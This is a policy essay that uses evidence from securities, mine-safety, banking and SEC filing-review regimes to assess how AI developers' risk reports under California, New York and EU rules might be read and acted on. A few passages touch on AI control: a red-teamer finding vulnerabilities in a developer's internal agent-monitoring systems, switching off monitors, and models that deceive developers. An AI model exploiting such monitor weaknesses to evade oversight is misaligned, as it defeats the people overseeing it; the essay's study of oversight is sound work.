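In the 2000s, the European Union tried to give all its members the same securities rules. The Market Abuse Directive dealt with insider dealing and manipulation. The Transparency Directive required listed companies to publish yearly and half-yearly reports by set deadlines. Member states had to write both directives into national law and did so at different times.

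*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) used those delays. If one country adopts a directive in January and a similar country adopts it in September because its parliament was slow, comparing share trading in the two countries during the months in between shows the directive's effect. The same changes in interest rates and the same world news would have affected trading in both. The method works only if the delay is unrelated to the state of the country's stock market. A delay caused by a crowded parliamentary timetable fits that condition fairly well.

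Liquidity rose significantly after adoption. It rose more where governments implemented the directives strictly and where securities regulation had traditionally been stringent. Christensen, Hail and Leuz found that the common rules, which were meant to bring countries closer together, left those that started with weak regulation further behind.

This is probably because reporting rules inform outsiders only if they believe the reports. An investor who thinks nobody will punish false reports has little reason to trade on one, whatever the law requires it to contain. Where a regulator checks filings and takes offenders to court, the same report is more useful to its readers. Companies there also face a greater risk of punishment if they manage their earnings to please investors.

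The evidence on strict enforcement is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Parliamentary delays are close to random, but strict enforcement is not, because countries with strong securities regulators also tend to have better courts, more financial journalists and more professional investors. Any of these could make a new report more useful. Leuz (2011) points out that EU countries already banned insider trading and required financial reports, so the study measures the effect of tightening existing rules and can't show what would happen in a country that had none. The directives also combined reporting with action against insider trading, so even the average effect can't be credited to reports alone.

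The European result still matters for the American state AI laws, which have mostly the same wording but give state offices different powers. If enforcement affects AI reports as it seems to have affected company accounts, states with nearly the same law could get very different results.

### Mine-safety records in company accounts

Share prices and trading costs are very different outcomes from safety. Leuz and Wysocki also noted a lack of evidence on "real effects", meaning changes in what firms do. Some of the best evidence on real effects comes from American mines.

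In 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large financial reform. One section required any company that files with the SEC and operates a mine to include its safety record in each periodic report, including citations from the federal mine-safety agency. It also required the company to promptly file a separate incident report after an *imminent danger order*, which an inspector issues to remove miners from an area where they could be killed or seriously hurt at any moment.

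The safety agency already published these records, so anyone could look up how many citations a mine had received. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, saw that this made the section unusually useful for research. In most studies, a new duty gives readers new facts and also changes how those facts are delivered, whereas this section changed only the delivery.

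Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners don't. The safety agency inspected both groups and posted their records on its website, but only the SEC filers also had to put the records in their financial reports. In a conference draft, the researchers found that citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the filers' mines relative to the others. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reported figures from another draft, which covered 151 SEC-registered owners. In that draft, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%.

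Labour productivity fell as safety improved, which makes the safety result more believable. A mine that slows down to shore up a roof or clear coal dust will produce less per worker, but a company that had only improved its paperwork would have no obvious reason to dig less coal.

Citations are harder for a mine owner to manipulate than injury counts, because government inspectors write the citations while mine operators report injuries themselves. An owner with newly attentive shareholders has a motive to leave out minor injuries. Citations could still mislead if inspectors began to treat large listed companies differently after the 2010 disaster. Counting citations per hour of inspection adjusts for changes in how long inspectors stayed, but not in how strict they were. Citations and injuries fell by similar amounts, so it seems most likely that safety really improved, though perhaps by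 somewhat less than the headline figures.

### Why the same facts had a new effect

If the facts were already public, readers must have been missing them. A fund manager with shares in two hundred companies reads annual reports but doesn't search a mine-safety database, and may not know it exists. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues studied share prices and mutual fund holdings, and concluded that greater awareness of safety was a likely reason for the change. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early draft of their paper, reported that a company's value fell by 0.39% on average when it disclosed an imminent danger order, which is $3.9 million for a company worth $1 billion.

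That price fall is weaker evidence about format than it looks, because companies disclose these orders within days. Some investors may have been reacting to a recent event rather than to old information in a new place. This is less of a problem for the fall in citations and injuries, because it concerns all the records, most of which had been on the website for some time.

Investors may not have been the only new readers. Before 2010, a mine's citations mainly concerned its managers and the safety agency. Once the citations appeared in the annual report, the chief executive, lawyers and directors also had to look at them, because they were personally responsible for that document. A director who saw 40 serious citations listed under the company's name might well have asked about them before any shareholder did. The study cannot fully separate the effect of shareholder pressure from that of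 embarrassment in the boardroom. The difference matters for AI because a confidential report can't create shareholder pressure, but it could still cause embarrassment if senior people have to read and approve it.

A reporting duty can be useful even if it reveals no new facts. The mine-safety section moved existing facts into a document that people with influence over the company already read, and put them next to the profits in a form that let readers compare one owner with another. California's release reports are public, like the old mine-safety records, but hardly anyone outside the field may read a developer's frank account of a dangerous capability. The same account could have more effect in a document that investors, insurers or large customers read before they commit money.

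Those readers care about safety only as far as it affects them. A fatal accident can close a mine for months and bring lawsuits, so even a shareholder who cares only about profit has some reason to want fewer accidents. But the worst harms that frontier AI laws address would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer and buy nothing from it. Investors might still react to a report of such a risk, because a catastrophe or a government ban could destroy the company. They could also take a report of dangerous capability as good news about the model's power.

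### Many readers with money at stake

In all these studies, readers could act alone, without a regulator's permission and without waiting for SEC staff to read the filing. A shareholder who disliked a report could sell the next morning, and a dealer who distrusted it could quote a worse price. It also mattered little if most of the thousands of readers paid no attention, because a few careful traders can move a price.

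None of this evidence supports the quarterly summaries of AI risk, because developers send them privately to a state office. Investors can't react to the summaries, and researchers can't compare one developer's with another's, so only the office has access to the benefit that existing filers got on the Bulletin Board. Secrecy may be justified, but it excludes the outside readers who were responsible for most of the effect in the financial cases.

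In the mine-safety study, the federal safety agency already had the citations, because its own inspectors had written them, and it could fine a mine or close part of it. Injuries fell further when the records also reached readers of financial reports. The study therefore measures what those readers added when the regulator already had the information. Neither it nor the studies of share prices estimate what a regulator gains when a company tells it something in private.

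## How often should reports be due?

More frequent reports give readers fresher information, but they cost more to prepare and can change how managers behave. Company accounts offer the longest record of these effects because the United States shortened the interval in steps. Companies reported yearly after the 1934 Act, and the SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Many companies reported more often than the law required, by choice or because their stock exchange wanted it, so researchers can compare companies on different schedules in the same year.

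### What happened when companies reported more often

Butler, Kraft and Weiss (2007), in *The Effect of Reporting Frequency on the Timeliness of Earnings*, asked whether share prices reflect a company's earnings sooner when it reports more often. For example, if a good year will eventually lift a company's shares by 20%, a price that has risen 15% by midsummer is reflecting the news faster than one that has risen 5%. In 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973, they found little difference in speed between companies that reported quarterly and those that reported half-yearly. Prices did begin to reflect earnings sooner at companies that chose to switch to quarterly reports, but not at companies that the SEC forced to switch.

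That result weakens the case for a mandate. A company that volunteers for quarterly reports may also start talking more to analysts and the press, which could explain why prices adjusted faster, while a company that files only because it has to may change nothing else.

A later study of almost the same years was more favourable to frequent reporting. Fu, Kraft and Zhang (2012), in *Financial Reporting Frequency, Information Asymmetry, and the Cost of Equity*, found that more frequent reporting narrowed the gap in knowledge between investors and lowered the *cost of equity*, the return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. They found similar effects when they looked only at changes in reporting frequency that the SEC had imposed.

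Both findings can be true. If a few well-informed traders have already pushed a share to the right price, a quarterly report will not get it there sooner. But everyone else will still learn from the report what those traders knew, and investors who are less afraid of trading against an insider will accept a lower return. An official who oversees AI developers is in much the same position as the uninformed investor, so the narrower gap between informed and uninformed investors is the more relevant result.

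Frequent reporting also seems to have reduced investment. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared companies whose reporting became more frequent between 1950 and 1970 with companies whose schedule stayed the same. Investment fell substantially in the first group relative to the second. A new factory brings start-up costs at once and sales perhaps a year later, so several quarterly reports in a row may show only the costs. This gives a manager who worries about the share price a reason not to build it. Investment could also have fallen because better-informed shareholders stopped wasteful projects, but the study's further tests pointed towards short-term thinking by managers.

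Britain's experience doesn't fit that pattern. Britain began requiring quarterly statements from listed companies in 2007, under the Transparency Directive, and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found that the 2007 rule had no material effect on how much companies invested, although more analysts followed the companies and more managers published forecasts. It also found that fewer than one company in ten had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015, and that those that stopped did not start investing more.

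The most encouraging result comes from banking. In *Banks' Financial Reporting Frequency and Asset Quality*, Balakrishnan and Ertan (2018) studied banks across countries and found that loan quality improved when banks reported more often. A bank can disguise a bad loan for a while by lending the borrower enough to keep up the interest payments. More frequent reports probably leave less time for this before somebody asks about the loan. But countries that tighten reporting may tighten bank supervision at the same time, which could explain some of the improvement.

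The conflict is partly due to differences in what the reports contained. The American companies had to give sales and profit figures, while a British company could satisfy the 2007 rule with a few paragraphs of narrative. A rule that requires so little is unlikely to do much good or harm. California's quarterly summary, which has no required contents, looks more like the British statement.

The studies also measured both harmful and desirable outcomes. The economy loses when a manufacturer cancels a profitable factory, but a bank that makes fewer loans to people who can't repay is doing what its supervisor wants. Frequent reports might lead an AI developer to hold back a risky internal use of a model, or to cut safety research that would take two years to produce results.

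Pressure from shareholders, who could see the figures and sell their shares, seems to have reduced investment. Shareholders can't see a confidential summary of AI risk, so the American state laws should largely avoid this problem.

### The SEC's half-yearly proposal

The United States may now partly reverse the change it made in 1970. On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting listed companies replace their three quarterly reports each year with one half-yearly report. They would still file an annual report. A company would choose by ticking a box in its annual report and could not switch again until the next one. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains that the half-yearly report would have the same kinds of content as a quarterly one and the same deadline, 40 or 45 days after the period ends, depending on the company.

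In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that the current rules stop companies and their investors from choosing the reporting interval that suits them. He hopes a lighter burden will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. President Trump had called for six-monthly reports in September 2025 because he wanted companies to manage for the long term, according to EIN Presswire's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). The American study of investment gives some support to Trump's argument about long-term management, but the British one gives it almost none.

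Many of the people who read the reports object to half-yearly filings. The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute warned that these would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). A survey found that investors mostly wanted to keep quarterly reports (Cohn 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, also warned that a system with more options may leave the market less standardized.

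Even if the SEC adopts the option, perhaps few companies will use it. Michele Kloeppel, a partner at the law firm Thompson Coburn, told Governance Intelligence that companies will probably be reluctant to switch until their peers do. EIN Presswire expects many of those that switch to keep publishing important financial figures every quarter, at least at first, partly to stay in touch with investors. The same thing happened in Britain. Nasdaq's listing rules also require quarterly information, so the exchange would have to change them.

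Mondaq's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting for public companies* (2026) notes that the SEC took comments until July 6 and asked about two other designs. One would make semiannual reports mandatory for all companies, and the other would offer the choice only to certain smaller companies. The option was still a proposal in late November. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) expected final rules on some of the agency's pending proposals in early 2027 but did not single out this one.

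An American company that switched to half-yearly reports would do so publicly, and investors who disliked the change could sell their shares. By contrast, an AI developer that switched from quarterly to yearly summaries under California's law would have to tell only the state, so investors and researchers might never find out.

### How old is the information in an AI report?

If someone reads the latest report at a random time, the average age of its information is the delay before publication plus half the interval between reports. If a quarterly report describes a company on March 31 and comes out on April 30, its information is one month old when it appears and four months old when the next report replaces it, or 2.5 months old on average. The information in a yearly report with a three-month delay is between three and 15 months old, or nine months on average.

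How much this matters depends on how fast AI is changing. A common measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. With a doubling time of four months, the schedules compare as follows.

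| Interval and delay | Average age | Age just before the next report | Growth in task length over the average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one month | 2.5 months | 4 months | 1.5-fold |
| Half-yearly, one month | 4 months | 7 months | 2-fold |
| Yearly, one month | 7 months | 13 months | 3.4-fold |
| Yearly, three months | 9 months | 15 months | 4.8-fold |

If the latest quarterly report gives a model's time horizon as 10 hours, the developer's best model has probably reached about 15 hours by the time an official looks it up. With the slower yearly report, it has probably reached about 48 hours.

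These figures depend on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would raise the growth to about 1.8-fold for the quarterly report and more than eightfold for the slower yearly one. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is uncertain whether the best models are still on the same curve.

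The delay before publication deserves as much attention as the interval between reports. Publishing a quarterly report immediately instead of a month after the quarter ends would cut the average age of the information from 2.5 months to 1.5. Switching to monthly reports with the same one-month delay would achieve the same reduction, but would triple the number of reports to write and read.

It also matters that all developers report as of the same date, and here Persson's worry about standardization applies to AI. If two developers are equally advanced, but one describes its models as of March 31 and the other as of June 30, the second will appear to be ahead by a factor of about 1.7 only because its date is later.

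This arithmetic shows roughly how fast a description of a model's abilities goes out of date, but it is only a loose guide to how fast a judgement about its safety does, because task length doesn't measure risk directly. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model that can do longer tasks may also have better safeguards around it. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same if, for example, a company gives its existing agents access to more of its systems or switches off a monitor that was slowing them down. A company can make such a change in an afternoon, and no regular reporting schedule would catch it quickly.

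### Fixed dates, launches and incidents

Most published AI safety assessments have been timed to model launches. METR's post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before launch is probably necessary but argues that it comes too late in a model's life to be enough. A company can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing the product or telling its staff to stop using it. Training is harder to undo, because someone can steal the weights once they exist, even if the company never uses the model.

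METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced that METR would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity", instead of assessing individual launches, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. For the first exercise, in February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to private information about how the companies used them. Afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described periodic assessment as "much more promising" than assessing a single model when it goes on sale, at least for risks from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

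The case for periodic reports, rather than reports tied to model releases, is strongest for safeguards that several models share. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A vulnerability in such a system could affect any agent it monitors, including agents built on models the company never releases, so it fits poorly in a release report about one model.

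A fixed date also removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch, an argument Arnold and Llerena attribute to METR. But it removes some of the regulator's leverage, because an assessment required before a launch can stop it, while a quarterly report may well describe a model that thousands of people are already using.

A developer that relies on fixed reporting dates is using evidence about its last models to judge the next ones. This is reasonable if its safeguards have a margin of safety. With quarterly reports and a one-month delay, the length of tasks that models can do is expected to double between the latest report and the next, so the margin would have to cover that growth.

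Reports due on fixed dates would also often arrive too late to reveal an unreleased model before its announcement. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A six-week period that starts at a random point in the calendar includes the end of a quarter a little under half the time. If the report arrives a month after the quarter ends, officials would receive it before the announcement only about one time in eight. They would still learn about the internal use eventually, along with any models that the company decided never to announce.

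Incidents need to be reported faster than periodic reports allow. OpenAI publicly explained its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026. A quarterly report covering July to September, filed a month after the quarter ended, would have reached officials at the end of October, more than three months later. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a small number of the most severe events would need an immediate response from the police or others. For the rest, where a full report would interfere with fixing the problem, the developer could send a simple notice at once and a thorough account later. The periodic report could then cover events that didn't meet the definition of an incident, but only if the law required it.

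Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, publicly commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The gap between its reports dated February and August 2026 was near the six-month limit. METR has kept a similar pace in its assessments. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the second round to August through October 2026.

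Independent checking adds to the delay. METR published its reviews of the automated research sections in the February and August reports on May 8 and November 5, each more than two months after the report. On a six-month schedule, an official who waited for such a review before acting would be relying on information that was on average more than five months old. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold in five months.

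## Do regulators read the reports they receive?

Enron, a Texas energy and trading company, sent the SEC annual reports until it went bankrupt in December 2001. SEC staff never reviewed the reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000, which covered most of Enron's worst accounting. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, traces how this happened.

The SEC division that reviews company filings had about 250 lawyers and accountants for more than 17,000 companies, or nearly 70 companies each. The staff gave priority to share sales and mergers, because many of them could not go ahead until the review was finished. First-time share offerings rose from 805 in 1995 to a peak of 1,350 in 2000, and the staff reviewed every one. They reviewed annual reports in whatever time was left, because leaving those unread did not hold anything up. In the 2001 fiscal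 year the division reviewed 2,280 of 14,600 annual reports, about 16%. It had not reviewed an annual report from 53% of companies in the previous three years.

Enron had received more attention than most companies. The SEC reviewed four of its annual reports in the decade before the collapse, three of them only because Enron had a deal pending. The review of the 1996 report took three days and produced no comments. The review of the 1997 report produced 15 comments and ended in February 1999. The SEC aimed to review each company again within three years of the end of its last review, so Enron's next review was due in 2002. In August 2001, after critical press reports, officials marked Enron's next annual report for review. That report was due in April 2002, but Enron never filed it.

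### Would reading have helped?

Enron's report for 2000 contained warnings. Footnote 16 described, in seven obscure paragraphs, transactions with an unnamed "related party", which turned out to be a partnership controlled by Enron's chief financial officer. In one, Enron apparently sold an asset worth $33 million for $100 million. Everyone the committee's staff consulted, including SEC staff, agreed that such transactions generally warrant more questions.

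But Enron filed that report in April 2001, and the committee's staff thought a review would probably have come too late to do more than hasten the collapse. Reviews were also shallow. One SEC employee called them a "desk audit", in which the reviewer checked that the required disclosures were there and made sense but left the numbers to the company's auditor. A reviewer working this way can spot an omission or an odd transaction but has little chance of catching a competent lie. The SEC had read Enron's 1997 accounts without noticing that they were inaccurate. Earlier reviews might still have made Enron explain itself more clearly, which could have discouraged some of the later deals.

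Publication did not guarantee careful reading either. All 15 analysts who covered Enron at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when the scandal broke. But at least one large investor, the pension manager TIAA-CREF, had kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio as early as 1998 because so much of the business was off the balance sheet.

### The three-year rule

Congress responded in section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the SEC to review every company that files periodic reports at least once every three years. PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process* notes that the reviews had no fixed interval before then. Section 408 also lists companies that deserve more attention, including those that have corrected their accounts, those with volatile share prices and the largest companies.

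The requirement to review companies at least every three years would not have protected Enron's shareholders. Counting from the end of Enron's last review, the SEC could have waited until February 2002, two months after the bankruptcy. The list of priorities would have helped more, because Enron was one of the country's largest companies.

The rule seems to have increased reading. Deloitte's *On the Radar* confirms that the division still gives every company some level of review at least once every three years, and in its performance figures for the mid-2010s, the SEC reported reviewing about half of companies each year. These reviews can cover the whole filing, the financial statements or a single topic. The 2001 figure of 16% left out the lightest reviews, so comparing it with the later share overstates the increase.

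### Reviews when staff are busy

Reviewers who find a problem send the company a *comment letter*, and the SEC has published these letters since 2004. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) uses them to study what happens when too many filings arrive at once. The sample contains 26,620 annual reports from 2005 to 2013, of which 7,386 drew a letter. About 71% of the reports covered years ending in December, so most of the work lands in the same few weeks.

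The absence of a letter could mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong or that nobody reviewed the report. Gunny and Hermis therefore jointly estimated the probability that the SEC reviewed a report and the probability that a review led to a letter. They estimated that companies with a December year-end were 1.56% less likely to receive a letter. In the raw figures, these companies were more likely to receive one, because the largest companies tend to have December year-ends and also attract the most letters. The result therefore depends on how well the model adjusts for size.

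The letters that the SEC sent in busy periods were more likely to make the company correct its accounts. Gunny and Hermis conclude that the staff concentrate on the worst cases when time is short, and they found no sign that the staff missed serious problems. The first conclusion is more secure than the second, because a serious problem that the SEC missed might never appear in the data. The correction rate can also rise without the staff reading any more closely. If 4 letters in 100 lead to a correction and the staff drop ten trivial letters, the rate becomes 4 in 90.

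*Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2019) studies periods when an unexpected number of share sales and mergers takes up SEC reviewers' time. Its results suggest that the SEC's letters about periodic reports get worse in those periods. The same competition for staff left Enron's reports unread during the boom in new share offerings. Unexpected surges are more worrying than the December rush, which comes every year, because staff cannot arrange their work around them in advance.

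The result also depends on who reads the reports. Do and Zhang (2017), in *Styles of regulators*, collected data by hand on individual SEC staff members and found that each had a recognisable style. These differences had "surprisingly large" effects on what the letters covered, what it cost companies to fix problems, and the quality of their later accounts. A large division can partly offset this by rotating companies among reviewers, but an office with one specialist can't.

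Even when regulators read reports, they can take months to respond. In Gunny and Hermis's sample, the first comment letter went out an average of 152 days after the company filed, and later in busy periods. The reviews themselves were fairly quick, averaging about 48 days from 2019 to 2023 according to Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review*. If an AI regulator took 152 days to ask its first question about a quarterly summary, the next summary would arrive before it asked.

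### Banks that report too much

American banks have created a different problem by sending more reports than anyone could read. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering or certain other crimes must send a *suspicious activity report* to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, usually within 30 days. These are incident reports, so their number has no natural limit. In the 2023 fiscal year, FinCEN received about 4.6 million from banks and other financial businesses.

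Estimates of how many bank reports the police use are poor. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members in 2018. Among those that kept records, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. That figure comes from an industry that wants to file fewer reports, and it leaves out cases in which an investigator used a report without contacting the bank. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But this figure doesn't show what share of reports they used, and the survey question also covered routine records of large cash transactions.

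Both figures could be right. If 10,000 investigators each used ten suspicious activity reports a year, nearly all the investigators would call the system useful even though about 98% of the reports went unused.

Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled why banks report so much. In the model, the bank knows more than the government about how suspicious a transaction is. It pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but reporting an innocent one costs it only the filing expense. A modest fine makes the bank monitor its customers and report the most suspicious transactions. As the fine grows, the bank reports weaker suspicions to protect itself. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

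This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. Suppose a bank sees 10,000 unusual transactions. A hundred of them have a 20% chance of being money laundering, 900 have a 2% chance, and the other 9,000 have a 0.1% chance. Filing a report costs $100, and the bank always pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that is money laundering. The bank therefore files a report whenever the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine exceeds $100. Investigators have time for 100 reports and choose them at random.

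| Fine | Reports filed | Guilty transactions among them | Expected number that investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 47 | 0.5 |

The highest fine more than doubles the number of guilty transactions in the files, but investigators find almost none of them. Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they have a reason to hold back their weakest suspicions.

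The example exaggerates the damage because real investigators do not choose reports at random. They can search the database for a name that has come up in another case, so a report that nobody read when it was filed may help to convict someone months later. Over-reporting does most harm when officials use the reports to decide where to look, and less when they already have a suspect.

The number of quarterly AI summaries cannot grow in the same way, because developers file them on a fixed schedule. A nervous developer could write longer summaries, but shorter ones seem more likely in California, where the law sets no minimum contents. Incident reports are more like the banks' reports. The narrow state definitions make a flood of reports unlikely, but the House draft's broader definition could produce one, especially if developers faced heavy fines for failing to report an incident.

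### Two posts in California

If six companies met the revenue test and all filed quarterly, California would receive 24 summaries a year. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Each position would cover three developers, compared with nearly 70 companies for each SEC reviewer in Enron's time, so the number of reports alone should not be a problem.

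The budget papers describe the task as setting up channels for developers and the public to send reports, and don't mention analysing those reports. The two posts are a tiny part of Cal OES, which has about 1,900 and mainly coordinates the response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The same budget proposed three posts and $668,000 for the agency to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The California State Assembly's *Hearing Agenda* (2026) lists eight further requests for the agency in the governor's May revision, none of them for SB 53.

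This imbalance may be partly an accident of drafting. Because SB 53 was amended late, lawmakers' cost estimates left out Cal OES. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that the amendments also removed risk assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosure requirements and required confidential summaries for Cal OES instead. Lawmakers therefore left Cal OES as the only outside reader of those assessments without first working out what it would need.

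The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, would get eight posts and $2.2 million in the first year. An analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of the bill also estimated eight posts, when the department expected to review incident reports itself. The posts were for attorneys, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries. Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* also reports about $250,000 a year for consultants. Under these proposals, California would employ four times as many people to enforce the law as to receive the reports, and the enforcers would be mostly lawyers and support staff.

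### What a reader would need to know

Suppose a developer writes in a summary that its model failed all ten attempts to break into a simulated company network. A careful reader would ask whether the model had the right tools, how long it ran, whether its safeguards were switched on, and why the developer stopped at ten attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a dangerous ability. Someone without experience of capability evaluations could be reassured by the same sentence.

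Cal OES has some relevant expertise. It runs the reporting portal through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff should be able to understand a cyberattack test, but biological weapons and models that deceive their developers need different specialists. Cal OES has also hired at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, who moved there from Oxford after finishing his part of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that gives advice on carrying out SB 53. Another of the report's thirteen writers went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. The state has to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees, which can pay more.

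A specialist would also need a way to ask questions. When the SEC sends a comment letter, the company has ten days to respond, and the exchange can go through several rounds. SB 53 has no such procedure for the summaries, so an official with questions would have to rely on the developer's goodwill or on the Attorney General.

An incident would take up the same two people's time. The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports but makes reviewing the summaries optional, much as the SEC had to deal with share sales but could leave annual reports for later. After a breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, officials would probably put off the summaries first, in the weeks when a developer's earlier account of its safeguards was most worth checking.

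New York's new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long experience reading regular financial filings, but not reports on AI models. The office can charge developers for its costs, which is an advantage because it does not have to compete with disaster relief for funds. But the money will not help much if state salaries are too low to attract people who can judge a capability evaluation.

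The European Commission has the largest staff of the three and the most to read. It says its AI Office has more than 125 people, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. Most of them don't assess dangerous capabilities, because the safety unit is only one of several and the office also promotes AI research and use and enforces other parts of the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help evaluating risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The office will need people who can do such evaluations to make use of the sample test outputs in each model report.

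Outsiders may never find out how well California's two posts work, because Cal OES has no duty to publish its questions about the summaries, or even to report how many it has read. Researchers could study the SEC because it publishes its comment letters.

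## Do reports change what regulators do?

American banks send their regulators detailed accounts, called *call reports*, every quarter. Regulators use them for *off-site monitoring*, which means supervising a firm through the reports it files instead of by inspecting it. A bank failure has a date and a cost, so researchers can check whether earlier reports showed signs of trouble and what regulators did before the bank failed.

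### Could bank reports predict failure?

Examiners who visit a bank rate it from 1 (strong) to 5 (close to failure). In the 1980s the rating was called CAMEL, for capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995) tested how long a rating stays useful by comparing it with a forecast based only on call reports.

They took seven figures from each bank's report for the end of 1985, including its equity, overdue loans and net income as shares of its assets. They estimated how each figure related to failure over the two years from April 1986. Then they put the figures for the end of 1987 into the same formula and ranked the banks by their predicted chance of failing between April 1988 and March 1990. They also ranked the banks by their latest examination rating. For each ranking, they counted how many of the banks that failed were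 in the worst tenth.

| Data behind the bank's latest rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |
| All banks | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |

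Examiners' recent ratings predicted bank failures slightly better than a formula based on the banks' reports. Once the sample included ratings more than two quarters old, the formula did better, even though it used only public accounts and the examiners had seen confidential files. In the published version of the study, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), the ratings start to become noticeably less informative in the second or third quarter after the examination.

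The comparison is a little unfair to examiners, who never meant the rating as a forecast of failure. If a bad rating leads to a rescue and the bank recovers, the rating counts as a false alarm. The reports are also accurate partly because examiners make banks admit to bad loans, which then appear in the next call report. Cole and Gunther therefore recommended off-site monitoring to complement examinations.

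Banks' reports predicted failure well enough to help regulators decide where to send examiners, but not which banks to close. Of 9,880 banks, 244 failed. The worst-ranked tenth based on these reports contained 988 banks, including about 215 of those that failed, so nearly four in five of the flagged banks survived the next two years. Regulators used such forecasts to bring examinations forward and to send their most experienced examiners to troubled banks.

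Estimating the formula also required data on 50 to 100 bank failures, according to Cole and Gunther, but only 11 American banks failed in 1994. AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they can't yet test which figures in a developer's report predict them.

### Prompt corrective action

Regulators don't always act on a warning. In 1991, the Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. It proposed tripwires, specific unsafe practices that would require the regulator to respond. Congress passed a law that year creating tripwires for one measure, a bank's capital.

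A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Under the *prompt corrective action* rule, regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the limits that applied during the financial crisis. "Tier 1" capital is the most dependable kind, and risk-weighted assets count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

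| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital / average total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
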